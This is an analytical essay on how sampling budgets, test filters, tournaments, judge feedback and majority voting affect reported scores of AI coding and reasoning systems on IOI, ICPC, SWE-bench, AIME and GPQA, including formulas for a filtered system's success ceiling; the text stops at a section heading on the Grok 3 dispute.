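Later accounts have mixed up these scores. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, write that o1-ioi achieved gold by generating up to 10,000 programs and filtering them. It fell well short of gold with its filter and passed the threshold only without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) more accurately describes the 2024 result as a narrow miss for bronze.

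OpenAI also tested o1-ioi on simulated Codeforces contests. The model's rating was 1,807 without a filter, 2,092 when the system rejected any program that failed the public tests, and 2,214 with the full procedure. Most of the gain therefore came from filtering on example tests, which were still useful two years after AlphaCode.

### o3 and checks inside the sample

OpenAI later ran its o3 model on the same six olympiad problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions. The model scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold. The system drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. It did not cluster the samples, use a scoring model or prompt separately for subtasks.

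With o3, much of the checking happened within each sample. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how o3 would often write a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust. It ran both programs on small random inputs and compared the outputs. If they differed, it could revise the fast program before finishing. OpenAI's engineers had built similar checks around o1-ioi by hand, but o3 learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

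Sample counts are harder to interpret when a system can test and discard programs within a single sample. If AlphaCode wrote two programs, tested both and discarded one, evaluators would count two samples, but when o3 did the same within one chain of reasoning, it counted as one. The two systems may do similar work, even though AlphaCode appears to rely much more on selection. A pass@1 score for o3 already includes some filtering, much as METR's single runs did when the agent chose among six commands at every step.

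The remaining outside filter was crude and may not have contributed much. Samadi and colleagues tried a similar rule on gpt-oss-120b, an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On the 2025 olympiad, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, compared with 300.10 for random picks. A model can reason longer because it is checking its work carefully or because it is stuck. If the rule didn't help o3 either, o3's success came mainly from better samples.

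The o3 result meets the conditions on information and scoring, because the system has access to the amount of computation each sample used and the official tests determined the score. It is weaker evidence than the 213-point result that the procedure was fixed in advance, because OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, when the problems and tests were already available. However, OpenAI states that the olympiad took place after the model's training data ended, and that it searched for leaked copies of the problems.

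### Choosing without the judge at IOI 2025

At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI reported a score of 533.29, which would have placed sixth among the human contestants. It did not disclose its selection method or computing budget, so outsiders can't check either. Research teams working with open-weight models have published much more about their systems.

Samadi and colleagues built GenCluster, which used gpt-oss-120b to generate up to 5,000 programs per subtask. Like o1-ioi, it grouped programs by their outputs on test inputs that the model had written. It then ranked the clusters in a tournament, where the program with the longest reasoning represented each cluster. The model compared two representatives at a time and picked a winner. Each cluster had ten matches, and the system submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins.

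The team compared this tournament with simpler rules. Every rule chose from the same 5,000 programs per subtask and could submit 50 per problem.

| How the system chose its submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common overall | 314.22 |
| Tournament between clusters | 446.75 |

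According to Ficek and colleagues, the gold threshold was 438.3, so only the tournament reached it. Choosing the largest clusters, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. Samadi and colleagues suggest that voting rules fail on these problems because the model rarely writes a correct program. When correct programs are rare, the programs in each of the largest clusters are likely to share a mistake. The evidence for AlphaCode's rule therefore doesn't apply to problems that are much harder for the model.

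GenCluster's selector needed no hidden tests, and the official graders scored its submissions. But the team compared selection rules and picked the best of four models on the same six problems for which it reported the winning score. That score came from a single run and was less than nine points above the gold threshold. A variant that ranked clusters by average rating instead of wins scored 441.11, which also earned gold, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one lucky choice, but a run on new problems would be better evidence.

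The olympiad had 39 subtasks, so writing 5,000 programs for each made 195,000 in total. This took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that a budget this large may be impractical for some real-time uses. The contest has two five-hour sessions, so a system that meets the submission limit may still need more time than contestants have.

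### Learning from the judge between rounds

GenCluster wrote all its programs before the judge scored any of them. Other systems submit a few programs and use the results to write better ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an early version of this approach for IOI 2025. After each round, the system added up to five recent failed programs and the judge's verdicts to the next prompt. With at most 1,000 programs and 50 submissions per problem, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 343.37, enough for a silver medal.

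Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expanded this method in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. In each round, their model wrote 40 programs from a prompt that included the judge's earlier verdicts and lessons from other subtasks. The model scored 439.28 within 2,000 generations, about one point above the gold threshold. On one problem that rewards gradual improvement, it passed 86 points after five rounds.

Every contestant receives the official judge's verdicts and may revise a program after seeing them. The information condition therefore allows a system to use them in this way too, within the limit of 50 submissions per problem, although this may look like oracle selection because the verdicts come from hidden tests. With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi received far more of these verdicts than the rules permit.

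For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues allow at most 50 rounds per *subtask*, whereas the olympiad allows 50 submissions per *problem*. A problem can have as many as twelve subtasks, so a system could stay within the first limit and exceed the second. However, they state that their method works under the official rules, and the earlier system it came from counted submissions by problem. They also report that a score of 507.66 is "achievable within 5000 generations". At 40 programs per round, that would take 125 rounds, so it would require larger rounds or a higher limit. The score of 439.28 is safer to quote as a contest result.

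The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), by contrast, lets university teams submit as often as they like. Each wrong submission adds 20 minutes to a team's time on a problem it eventually solves, but total time only separates teams that solved the same number of problems. For the 2025 finals, Yang and colleagues drew up to 1,000 programs per problem, submitted them after an initial filter, and solved ten of the twelve problems. Two of those ten took more than 100 submissions. A hundred wrong submissions would add over 33 hours to a team's time in a five-hour contest, but wouldn't drop it below a team that solved fewer problems. Because the rules allow so much selection by the judge, the number of problems solved is weak evidence of how well this system could choose among its own programs.

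Scores that rely on official verdicts describe performance in a contest, and they may not carry over to ordinary programming, because a programmer who asks for new software usually has no judge with a complete set of hidden tests. Ficek and colleagues give some idea of how much the judge's feedback could matter. They trained a large open-weight model, Ultra-CC, for contests and built a procedure called GenCorrect around it. Each round of GenCorrect draws up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from each other, and puts the resulting scores into the next prompt. On IOI 2025, a single sample from Ultra-CC scored 304 on average. One round of GenCorrect raised this to 343.9, and five rounds raised it to 502.0.

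The gain after the first round combines the judge's feedback with 40 more submissions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. At ICPC, where the judge reports only whether a program passed, Ultra-CC rose from 9.0 to 9.6 solved problems in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare pass or fail gives the model less information than separate scores for each subtask. A company with only a few pass-or-fail tests might therefore benefit less from repeated rounds than the olympiad scores would lead one to expect.

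### A run during the 2026 olympiad

The open-weight systems above all produced their IOI 2025 results after the contest. For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues ran a specially prepared version of Ultra-CC during the contest, before the problems became public. They had used the 2025 problems to choose their training data and selection method. The system had no internet access, worked within the same two five-hour sessions as the human contestants, and could submit 50 programs per problem.

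It scored 535.4 points, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by the top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) also reports Xu's score. Of the open-weight results here, this one best meets the four conditions. The team had no chance to tune its filter on the problems and had to draw every sample within the contest's time limit. But the olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so the result rests on the team's own account.

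The score from a single run also depends partly on luck. After the contest, the team ran its standard five-round procedure five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest was below Xu's. The system would probably beat the best human score on these problems again, though not every time.

Developers may design a model around selection, as Ficek and colleagues did. To produce more programs per hour, they stored the model's parameters at lower precision and changed how it generated text. In tests on IOI 2025, these changes made generation 3.7 times faster but lowered the average single-sample score from 59.4% of the available points to 52.8%. The team accepted worse individual programs because the filter would have more to choose from. A single-sample score would therefore be a poor guide to this system's contest result.

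### No human contestant writes a million programs

A natural objection to these results is that no human contestant works this way. A person might write a handful of drafts for a problem, while AlphaCode may write a million and discard nearly all of them. Even if both solve the problem, it seems wrong to call them equally good at programming.

On average, 0.73% of the programs written by AlphaCode's largest model passed the example tests. A human contestant with the same rank must have been much better at writing any one program. Someone who needs a program but has no examples to test it on should prefer the contestant's first draft to AlphaCode's. AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field, but that rank does not show that it programs as well as an average contestant.

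The objection is less convincing as a reason to disqualify the system's score. Contest rules limit time and submissions but not the number of drafts. People also reject ideas without writing them down, and nobody counts those. A count of drafts can be arbitrary, since a model such as o3 can write and discard several programs within one sample. Developers could reduce the number of samples by moving more of the trial and error into each one.

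Token counts measure the sampling budget better than program counts do. In the 2026 olympiad, Ultra-CC drew up to 1,800 programs per problem, less than 1/500 of AlphaCode's maximum. But its samples averaged about 84,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, in tests on the 2025 problems, while AlphaCode's programs were limited to 768 tokens. At that average, 1,800 samples would total about 150 million tokens per problem. AlphaCode's total was at most 768 million, about five times as many.

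The difference from human contestants is even clearer in the hardware. Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 graphics processors at once during the 2026 olympiad, which could amount to 7,600 processor-hours over ten hours for six problems. They describe the result as a comparison between systems under the same time and submission limits, not an "equal-resource comparison". This is a reasonable way to report it, since the score measures what the whole system achieved within the rules and the number of processors indicates what someone would need to repeat it.

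Many contest reports don't state how much computation the system used. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in an exhibition match and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. According to The Decoder, one of its developers told viewers that the system consisted of a model and a small program for using more computation on each problem. Without knowing how much computation it used, a customer with access to the same model can't tell whether they could afford to get the same results.

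## What a system delivers when its filter makes mistakes

Outside programming contests, users usually get whatever answer a system's filter accepts, even if it is wrong. Such a system can generate a correct answer to almost every problem somewhere among its samples and still deliver a wrong one about half the time.

### The success rate of a filtered system

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often a filtered system is right. Take one task and a system that draws N samples. The system picks at random among the samples that its filter accepts, and hands over nothing if the filter rejects them all. The result depends on N and three probabilities:

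- p, the chance that a single sample is right
- τ, the true-accept rate, which is the chance that the filter accepts a right sample
- f, the false-accept rate, which is the chance that the filter accepts a wrong sample

A sample is both right and accepted with probability a = τp. The filter accepts a sample of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p). It rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to hand over with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted sample is right with probability a/s, however many others the filter accepted. Multiplying the two gives

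success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling, a/s. More samples make the system more likely to return one, but they don't make an accepted sample more likely to be right. A system can therefore stop at the first accepted sample without lowering its success rate. In Iyengar's simulations on contest problems, stopping early cut spending by 5–25% and gave about the same success rate.

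Suppose 5% of samples are right, as in the earlier example, and the filter accepts every right sample (τ = 1) and 5% of the wrong ones. Then a = 0.05 and s = 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, so the ceiling is 0.05/0.0975, or 51%. The table compares this filter with a much stricter one.

| Samples drawn | Coverage | Success if f = 5% | Success if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
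| 100 | 99.4% | 51% | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 51% | 98.1% |

A typical batch of a hundred samples has five right ones and 95 wrong ones. A filter with a false-accept rate of 5% accepts about five of the wrong samples along with the five right ones, so about half the samples the system then chooses from are wrong. With a false-accept rate of 0.1%, a wrong sample gets through in only about one batch in ten.

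The rarer the right samples are, the stricter the filter has to be. A false-accept rate of 0.1% gives a ceiling of 98% when 5% of samples are right, but only 50% when 0.1% are. A test suite that works well for easy problems may therefore be inadequate for problems at the edge of a model's ability, where developers most want to draw many samples.

A small trial can hide the problem. If a filter accepts every correct sample, the gap between coverage and success is at most N × f. With ten samples and a false-accept rate of 0.1%, that is at most one percentage point, so the filter looks perfect. With the less strict filter in the table, success is 7 points below coverage at ten samples and 48 points below at a hundred.

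Filters also reject correct samples, which does the most harm when the system has few others to offer. Iyengar analysed attempts by an open-weight coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model judging the patches. A single unfiltered attempt fixed 32.5% of the bugs. This fell to 25.1% when the system delivered the patch only if the judge rated it above 0.5, because the judge rejected some correct patches. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one with four or more.

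*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) supports the ceiling with a separate analysis of a system that keeps sampling until a verifier accepts. It expresses the system's loss in terms of the difference between the true-accept and false-accept rates. This expression reduces to 1 − a/s when there is no tight limit on how far selection may shift the model's answers. The paper also shows that the system needs 1/s samples on average, which is about ten in the example with f = 5%.

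The formula assumes that samples are independent once the task is fixed. It also applies to one task at a time, so putting a benchmark's average p and f into it can give badly wrong results. Suppose 5% of samples are right on each of ten problems. If the filter accepts 5% of wrong samples on every problem, the average ceiling is 51%. If it accepts half of the wrong samples on one problem and none on the other nine, its average false-accept rate is still 5%, but the average ceiling is 91%. Real tests can be closer to the second case. Iyengar found that the example tests for AlphaCode's contest problems had a false-accept rate of zero on most problems and a high one on a few.

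Averaging p across problems misleads here just as it does for pass@k. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, its coverage at ten samples would be 96%, but the actual coverage was 61%.

### Picking the highest score

In best-of-n, the system hands over its top-ranked sample, so the ceiling depends on how often the very highest-scoring samples are right.

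Suppose a scoring model rates answers from 1 to 10, and 80% of the answers rated 7 or more are right. A filter that accepts any of these has a ceiling of 80%. Suppose also that only 40% of the answers rated 10 are right, because one plausible mistake always gets full marks. With a few samples, 10s are rare, and a system that picks the highest-rated answer does fairly well. With thousands, there is almost always at least one 10, and the system's success rate falls towards 40%. More samples can therefore make a ranking system worse at a task, which can't happen under the accept-or-reject formula. If the answers rated 10 were nearly always right, ranking would be the better method.

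Iyengar found that a scorer combining the ratings of many weaker verifiers did better than language-model judges on mathematics but worse on science. Choosing the scorer's top-rated answer gave a success rate of 86–93% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with about 81% for a filter made of the judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single call to one of the judges. The same model wrote the answers to both sets, so a developer who tested the scorer only on mathematics would have chosen the wrong selector for science.

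### When more judges lower precision

Taking a majority vote among several judges is a good remedy for an unreliable filter if the judges make unrelated mistakes. But if most of them accept the same wrong answers, the majority will accept those answers more consistently than a single judge would.

According to Iyengar, adding judges lowers the ceiling exactly when majority voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. In one of his examples, 40% of a model's answers are right. Judges always accept 90% of these and always reject the other 10%, so voting doesn't change how many right answers are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60% convince a judge 75% of the time, and the rest convince one only 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote of many judges accepts 60%, because it accepts nearly all of the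 convincing ones. The ceiling therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

With real judges, majority voting did little harm. Using eight language models as judges, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, acceptance rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, a slightly larger proportional rise for the wrong ones. A third of all the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed and measured success moved by no more than 0.3 points, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money. On GPQA, however, they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points to measured success at 64 samples.

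### Weak models and imperfect tests

Developers once hoped a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying again until its program passed the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. The paper used the original tests as the filter and the extended tests as the scorer, which meets the condition on scoring.

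For most models, they drew 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. This rate is the ceiling a/s, the accuracy a model would reach if it could resample without limit.

Weaker models had lower ceilings. For many of them, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so they could not have matched that accuracy with any number of attempts.

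Some of the wrong programs had obvious faults. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list, and CodeGen-6B wrote one that also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs were too slow on large inputs. A few failures are more debatable, such as a program that raised an error on an empty list when the task didn't clearly say how to handle one. Stroebl and colleagues also removed dozens of tasks because the tests were faulty or inconsistent. For the weakest models, some tasks had no passing program, so the true ceiling could be higher or lower than the estimate.

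The models in this experiment are from 2024 or earlier, so a buyer can no longer use it to choose a model. But the limit applies to models of any generation, whenever a single sample from one model is right more often than another model's accepted samples are.

Iyengar returned to the question in October 2026 and reported a result that looks opposite to that of Stroebl and colleagues, because the two papers use "false-positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is f in the formula. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, Iyengar found that this share rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

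A strong model's wrong programs can be harder to catch even though a smaller share of its accepted programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and its f, the share of its wrong programs that the tests accept, is 1.5%. In a thousand samples, the tests accept 100 right programs and about 14 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and has an f of 31%, the tests accept 850 right programs and about 47 wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted programs are wrong.

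Iyengar calls his result a replication, though for HumanEval and MBPP he reanalysed samples that the earlier team had released. He ran 80,403 contest programs himself and found the same ordering, but for only three models. The pattern is plausible, since a capable model's wrong program is more likely to fail on some rare input than on the first test.

A filter's error rate can change when the model changes, even if the filter doesn't. Scoring models have the same weakness, but it is easier to correct. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, the difference disappeared. A suite of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark to adjust, so developers can only correct the problem by improving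 the tests.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

In the earlier example, the system with f = 5% was right 51% of the time after a hundred samples and wrong the other 49%. With f = 0.1%, the system reaches the same success rate after only 14 samples, but it is wrong just 1% of the time and returns no answer the remaining 48%. A benchmark that counts only successes would give both systems the same score, but a hospital or a bank would find the second much more useful.

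Stroebl and colleagues measured how this affects the best number of attempts. On HumanEval, they gave a system one point for a right program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. They did not penalize computation. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they plotted. For some models, a high enough penalty made it best not to try.

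This happens because easy tasks leave the pool first. In the researchers' simplified example, based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

On the first attempt, the system has a 56% chance of delivering a right program and an 11% chance of delivering a wrong one. If the tests reject the first program, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard. The second attempt then has a 26% chance of delivering a right program and a 19% chance of delivering a wrong one. On the third attempt, a wrong program is more likely (21%) than a right one (15%). If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after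 one, and if it does ten times as much, the system should make no attempts.

These limits depend heavily on the assumed penalty. Without a penalty, the success rate never falls as the system draws more samples. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could use many more attempts. They could not explain the difference. Their results support setting a separate limit for each model and use rather than a general rule that a few attempts are always best.

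### How many accepted programs are wrong

The formula requires knowing roughly how often the tests are wrong, and someone usually has to read programs to estimate this. In 2022, AlphaCode's developers examined one passing program for each of 50 problems per dataset that a small version of their model appeared to have solved.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Samples drawn per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
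|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | about 8 | 200 | 30% |
| APPS | about 21 | 10,000 | 60% |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | about 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | about 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

APPS, another collection of programming problems, has more tests than HumanEval but did worse at filtering out wrong programs. Its problems are harder, and the model drew fifty times as many samples, so it had more chances to produce a wrong program that passed. Some problems may also have very few tests even when the average is high, and several tests may check nearly the same thing. The two versions of CodeContests show that better tests can help a lot. In the version that added tests and dropped the problems that still had too few, only 2 of the 50 programs were wrong, even with a million samples per problem.

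Fifty programs give only rough estimates, and the true figure for HumanEval could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The 4% for CodeContests leaves out programs that are correct but exceed the contest's time limits. When those are included, 46% of the passing programs were unacceptable. AlphaCode's simulated contest rankings didn't depend on these tests.

A program can also work correctly and still be unsuitable for its intended project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, though METR gives a margin of 19 percentage points either way because there were so few tasks.

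METR later published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four people who maintain projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

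The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Some disagreement among reviewers is therefore normal, and METR adjusted for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

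The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't fix the bug. Only the last two reasons are failures of the program. Whether a badly written but working patch counts as a false positive depends on what the user asked for. The tests may be a good filter for someone who wants a quick repair, but they let through far more patches that are unacceptable to a maintainer who has to look after the code for years. This lowers the ceiling on what the system can deliver to the maintainer.

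METR doesn't claim the models can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no comments from reviewers, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. But drawing more samples until one passes the same tests would not close the gap, because those tests don't measure what the maintainers object to.

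### Does a test at one budget support a claim about another?

A developer may test a system with eight samples per question and then sell a version that draws a hundred. The single-author preprint *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) examines what can be inferred from the test about the sold version's performance when the system returns the highest-scoring sample.

He began with 127 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 10,000 published solutions to each from an 8-billion-parameter model. For each problem, he set aside 2,000 solutions and scored the other 8,000 higher the more often their answers appeared among those 2,000. Average accuracy rose from 76.8% with one sample to 88.2% with 4,096. But accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 14 of the problems, and by 48 points on the worst of them.

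Ranking can explain those losses. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, a single sample may still be right, but drawing thousands of samples and choosing the most common answer removes that chance. Fitas found the same pattern in code ranked by how many machine-written tests it passed. Going from one sample to a hundred raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 71.5%, but accuracy fell on ten of the 164 tasks, including one where it fell by 72 points. A user whose questions resemble those ten tasks would be better off with one sample, even though a hundred samples give a higher average.

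Predicting the average is also difficult. The highest score among a hundred samples comes from the top 1% of the model's answers about 63% of the time, compared with only about 8% of the time for eight samples. A test with eight samples therefore provides little information about the answers that matter most when the system draws a hundred. Repeating the test would measure the eight-sample score more precisely but add little information about that top 1%.

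Fitas calculated how large the uncertainty can be. For the code tasks, he took the exact average accuracy at every budget from one to eight samples and looked for other patterns of right and wrong answers that would give the same eight figures. With a hundred samples, the accuracy these patterns gave ranged from 18.6% to 99.2%, while the actual figure was 71.5%. He makes clear that the extremes are possible but not necessarily likely. In practice, answers with higher scores are usually right more often, and assuming this narrows the range, although it may not remove the uncertainty.

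Testing up to ten samples would not be enough either. By his formula, even if the exact average is known for every budget from one to ten, the result for a hundred samples could, in the worst case, still fall anywhere in a range of about 74 percentage points.

The evaluator can fix this by recording each answer's rank by score among the model's answers, not just the averages, and checking a selection of the answers to see which are right. The same checked answers can then be used to estimate accuracy for any number of samples. For a hundred samples, the evaluator gives most weight to the highest-ranked answers, and for one sample, gives every rank equal weight.

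Checking more of the high-ranking answers helps, since large budgets depend on so few of them. On the code tasks, Fitas compared this approach with checking answers evenly across all ranks, using 500 checks for each. For each run, he recorded the largest error at any budget from one to a hundred samples. In the worst 5% of runs, this error was at least 14.3 percentage points with even checking and at least 6.0 with his method.

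The number of answers someone has to check grows only with the logarithm of the largest number of samples the system will draw, but the number the model has to generate grows in proportion to it. If a system will draw 10,000 samples, its developer has to generate roughly that many answers to find out what the top one in 10,000 looks like. Checking often takes the most work, as when an expert has to read each proof, so this could save a lot of effort. Fitas has shown the saving only on existing collections of answers, and his calculations assume independent samples and a scorer that doesn't change.

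Results from a pass-or-fail filter are easier to extrapolate, because the success rate on each task depends only on a and s. Iyengar used 32 samples per task to predict results for budgets of up to 8,192. With a simulated filter, the average error was 1.9 points. For systems that pick the highest score, his method did worse than extending a curve, and changing the assumed distribution of the top scores was enough to make the forecast several points too low. This agrees with Fitas's explanation of why those systems are hard to predict.

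### What running the same filter guarantees

The success rate of a system's selected answers can be fair even if the filter makes mistakes. If an independent scorer finds that the system is right 51% of the time, that figure already accounts for the filter's mistakes. Users who run the same model and filter, with the same number of samples and similar tasks, can expect the same average.

The guarantee weakens when the tasks or the model change. If the system with f = 5% moves to harder problems, where 1% of samples are right instead of 5%, the ceiling falls from 51% to 17%, even though the filter makes mistakes at the same rate. A new model may produce more right samples, but its wrong ones may also be harder to reject. Developers therefore need to measure the success rate again after either change. Iyengar used the oldest SWE-bench systems to predict the coverage of later ones, and with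 a small sample, every method he tried gave forecasts that were far too low.

Even under unchanged conditions, the guarantee covers only the average. A user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is right, because the filter has accepted every answer the system returns, right or wrong. So a developer who reports a filtered score should also state how often the system returns a wrong answer and how often it returns none, measured with the number of samples customers will get.

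## Majority voting in reasoning models

Many questions have no test that can check an answer. Someone who asks for the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, usually can't check it. But if the answer is a number, a system can sample many answers and take a majority vote.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 40 of these chains of reasoning for each question, took the number that followed "The answer is" in each, and returned the most common number, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

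The method relies on wrong answers agreeing with each other less often than right ones. In one example, about egg sales, two reasoning chains reach the correct answer of $18 by different routes, while a third makes a mistake and gets a different answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. The score of a much smaller model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. When the task was to join the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with or without voting, since voting can't select the right answer if the model hardly ever gives it.

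Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to it. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, about the same as a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

Majority voting uses only the samples themselves, with no answer key, so it meets the condition on information, and a developer can fix the rule in advance. Whether a voted score describes a product then depends on whether the product votes and how many samples it uses. Generating forty chains takes roughly forty times as much compute as generating one. Voting also requires comparable answers, so it doesn't work for essays or most programs, although AlphaCode got around this by grouping programs that behaved alike.

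### When a larger vote helps

As the number of samples grows, majority voting converges on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and its other answers are all different. The right answer has a small lead, so a large enough vote will select it. If the right answer appeared only 30% of the time and the wrong one stayed at 35%, a large vote would almost always select the wrong one.

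| Samples in the vote | Success if the right answer has 40% | Success if the right answer has 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 57% | 42% |
| 100 | 72% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 2% |

Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, barely reflects the difference between the two cases. With ten samples, it is 99% in the first case and 97% in the second, and with a hundred it is almost 100% in both.

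In the 30% case, a vote of ten still does better than a single sample because it discards mistakes that occur only once, but with more samples, the common mistake wins the vote.

Large votes also magnify small differences between models. If one model gives the right answer 40% of the time and another 30%, the gap between them grows from ten points on a single sample to 95 points after a vote over a thousand samples. Over a whole benchmark, the voted score approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

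For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, that share was well under half. Iyengar reports about 43% for a vote, compared with 27% for a single sample and 98% for coverage. He used samples that Brown and colleagues had released for 128 problems. In their own analysis, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from voting or from scoring models was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

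The model wrote the right answer at least once for 126 of the 128 problems, but voting returned it for only about 55. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems, and voting presumably failed on nearly all of those. On most of the other 30 or so failures, the right answer must have appeared more often but lost to a wrong answer that was more common still. Taking more samples would not help voting on either group.

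### What voting added to o1

Reasoning models such as o1 start from a much higher single-sample score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports its results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, which suits voting. With one sample per question, o1 averaged 74%. A vote of 64 samples scored 83%, and a trained scoring model choosing from 1,000 samples scored 93%.

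Voting helped o1 much less on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, raising its score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions, the score fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. That drop may be noise, since the voted score is consistent with 13 right answers on only 19 questions. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are spread over only a few options, and if a model makes the same mistake consistently, voting will select the wrong answer.

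The choice of measure also affected the comparison between o1 and o1-preview, an earlier version. On GPQA, o1 led by four points with single samples, but o1-preview led by 0.3 points with voting. On AIME, o1 led on both measures.

Only o1-preview was available to users at the time. It scored 44.6% on AIME with one sample and 56.7% with a vote, so someone who read about the 93% score and then used ChatGPT was using a different model and a different selector. OpenAI's charts showed single-sample scores as solid bars and voted scores as a shaded extension, as explained in the caption. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* notes that readers commonly missed what the shading meant.

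### The Grok 3 dispute

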